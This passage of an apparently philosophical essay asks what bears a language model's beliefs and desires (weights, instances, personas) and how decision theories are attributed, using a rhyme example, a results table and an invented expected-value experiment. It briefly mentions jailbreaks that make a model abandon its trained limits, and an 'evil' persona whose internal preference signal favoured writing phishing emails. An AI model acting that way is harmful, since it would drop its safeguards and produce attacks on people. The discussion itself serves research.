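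Beckmann and Butlin think that switching models replaces one mind with another. As a model reads and writes, it stores internal results for every token and uses them to compute later ones. In their example, Claude completes a rhyme for "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Before starting the next line, Claude represented the word "rabbit", which influenced the words leading up to it. If another model took over after "His hunger", it would get the text but not the stored results, so it would have to read the text from the start and might plan to end the line with "habit" instead. When the same model moves to another machine, it usually has to reread the text too, but it then computes almost exactly the same results as before.

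Of these candidates, Beckmann and Butlin therefore prefer the virtual instance, which is one model running one conversation on any hardware. They acknowledge that the argument assumes internal states matter. An interpretationist could reply that if both models keep acting on the same beliefs about the user's problem, the believer has not changed.

They also defend two views based on personas, which they define as stable characters that researchers can recognize across contexts. One reason is that users can sometimes "jailbreak" a model, or get it to abandon its trained limits, and it then acts as if it had suddenly acquired another character. Another is that some internal signals seem to depend on the persona. In one experiment they describe, a direction in a model's activations indicated how much it liked a task. For the default assistant, the signal was strong for creative writing and weak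 for phishing emails. When the model took on an "evil" persona, the signal became strong for phishing. The preference seems to belong to the persona, since the weights and the direction were the same.

Each candidate leads to different expectations about behaviour.

| What has the beliefs and desires | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|
| The model | The same beliefs and desires predict its choices in every conversation and character |
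| A virtual instance | Choices agree within a conversation more than between conversations, and change if another model takes over |
| A thread | Beliefs and desires formed early in a conversation still predict choices after another model takes over |
| A persona in one conversation | Beliefs and desires change when the character changes partway through, and differ between conversations with the same character |
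| A persona of the model | The same beliefs and desires return whenever the character does, in any conversation |

The evidence doesn't favour a single bearer for every belief and desire. When Mazeika and colleagues gave a model the identities of different politicians, its fitted utilities depended heavily on the politician, which favours the persona as the bearer. In Smolin and Wilder's branching experiment, answers that followed the same reasoning generally predicted one another better than answers from separate lines of reasoning, which favours the instance. But two leading models endorsed functional decision theory in 100 out of 100 answers, so this opinion is stable enough to belong to the model or its default persona. It may be best to ask what the bearer is separately for each belief or desire. Beckmann and Butlin also allow that no single answer may be correct.

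### Having beliefs and desires without having a decision theory

Even if a model has beliefs and desires, it may not have a decision theory. A dog that digs where it believes it buried a bone acts on a belief and a desire, but nothing it does distinguishes causal from evidential decision theory. Interpreters assume from the start that a system does what makes sense given its beliefs and desires. Their success shows that some assumption of this kind works, but not which exact rule the system follows.

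An interpreter's own decision theory can affect which beliefs they attribute to a model. Goldstein and Levinstein quote the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's definition of a desire as a disposition to act in ways that would tend to bring about what one wants if one's beliefs were true. "Bring about" sounds causal. Suppose a model takes only the opaque box in Newcomb's problem. An interpreter who assumes causal decision theory and a desire for money has to conclude that the model believes its choice affects what is in the box. An interpreter who assumes evidential decision theory instead can say that the model knows the contents are fixed and treats its choice as evidence about them. The choice fits both interpretations, so a researcher has to establish the belief separately, for example by asking the model whether a last-minute change of mind would alter the contents. The four tests then apply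 as they do to any other principle.

Similarly, a preference against quoting prices and a norm against quoting them may produce the same behavior in a model for a long time. We would have more reason to attribute the norm if the model applied it to unfamiliar cases, and if it corrected itself after quoting a price by mistake.

### A model told to maximise expected value

An invented case illustrates the difference between obeying a principle and holding it. A researcher offers a model three choices under three different system prompts, each in a new conversation.

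| Choice | Told to maximise expected value | No instruction | Told to avoid all risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure 40 dollars or a 50% chance of 100 | Gamble | Sure 40 | Sure 40 |
| Sure 60 dollars or a 50% chance of 100 | Sure 60 | Sure 60 | Sure 60 |
| Sure 60 dollars or an 80% chance of 100 | Gamble | Gamble | Sure 60 |

When instructed to maximise expected value, the model does so every time. Suppose it also does so for hundreds of new gambles, whatever the order of the options. The principle then fits its choices, predicts new ones and correctly predicts how they change with the payoffs. Without the instruction, the model's choices match those of someone who values money at its square root. These differ from the expected-value choices only in the first row, so a researcher who had tested only the other two rows would have thought the instruction made no difference.

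Removing the instruction changes a choice, so the instruction has a causal role. The model may still be using a rule of thumb instead of calculating expected values.

An interpretationist could say that the model wants to maximise expected value in the first conversation and wants something else in the others. Goldstein and Levinstein note that an agent's apparent desires can be "parasitic on explicit instructions" in this way. A simpler hypothesis is that the model wants to do what the prompt asks in all three conversations but has different beliefs about what that is. This explains every column with one desire, although for the middle column we also have to suppose that the model assumes the user is cautious unless told otherwise. The researcher could test this by telling the model, without mentioning expected value, that the user makes thousands of such bets and cares only about the total.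 If the model then takes the gamble in the first row, its caution depended on what it assumed about the user.

Either way, we shouldn't attribute the principle to the weights. In every conversation, the model has the ability to apply expected value and a tendency to follow instructions. It is like an employee who maximises expected profit at work because that is company policy, but keeps their own savings in the bank. We would not infer from the employee's work that they accept the policy as the right way to choose.

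We might attribute the principle to a persona even if we can't attribute it to the weights. Suppose we tell a model only that it is Ada, a professional gambler, without instructing it how to choose, and Ada maximises expected value in every conversation. We could then predict Ada's choices from the principle, but not the assistant's. If we instead describe Ada as someone who always maximises expected value, we are in effect instructing the model to do so.

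To test whether the model or a persona holds the principle firmly or merely obeys the prompt, the researcher could add an instruction that conflicts with the principle. A model that merely obeys should switch as soon as the prompt tells it to avoid all risk, as this one does. A model that held the principle might comply but point out that the user will lose money on average, or it might recommend maximizing expected value when a user asks how to choose. Such comments could also be a habit from training, so they would be stronger evidence if the model made them only when the cautious choice had the lower expected value.
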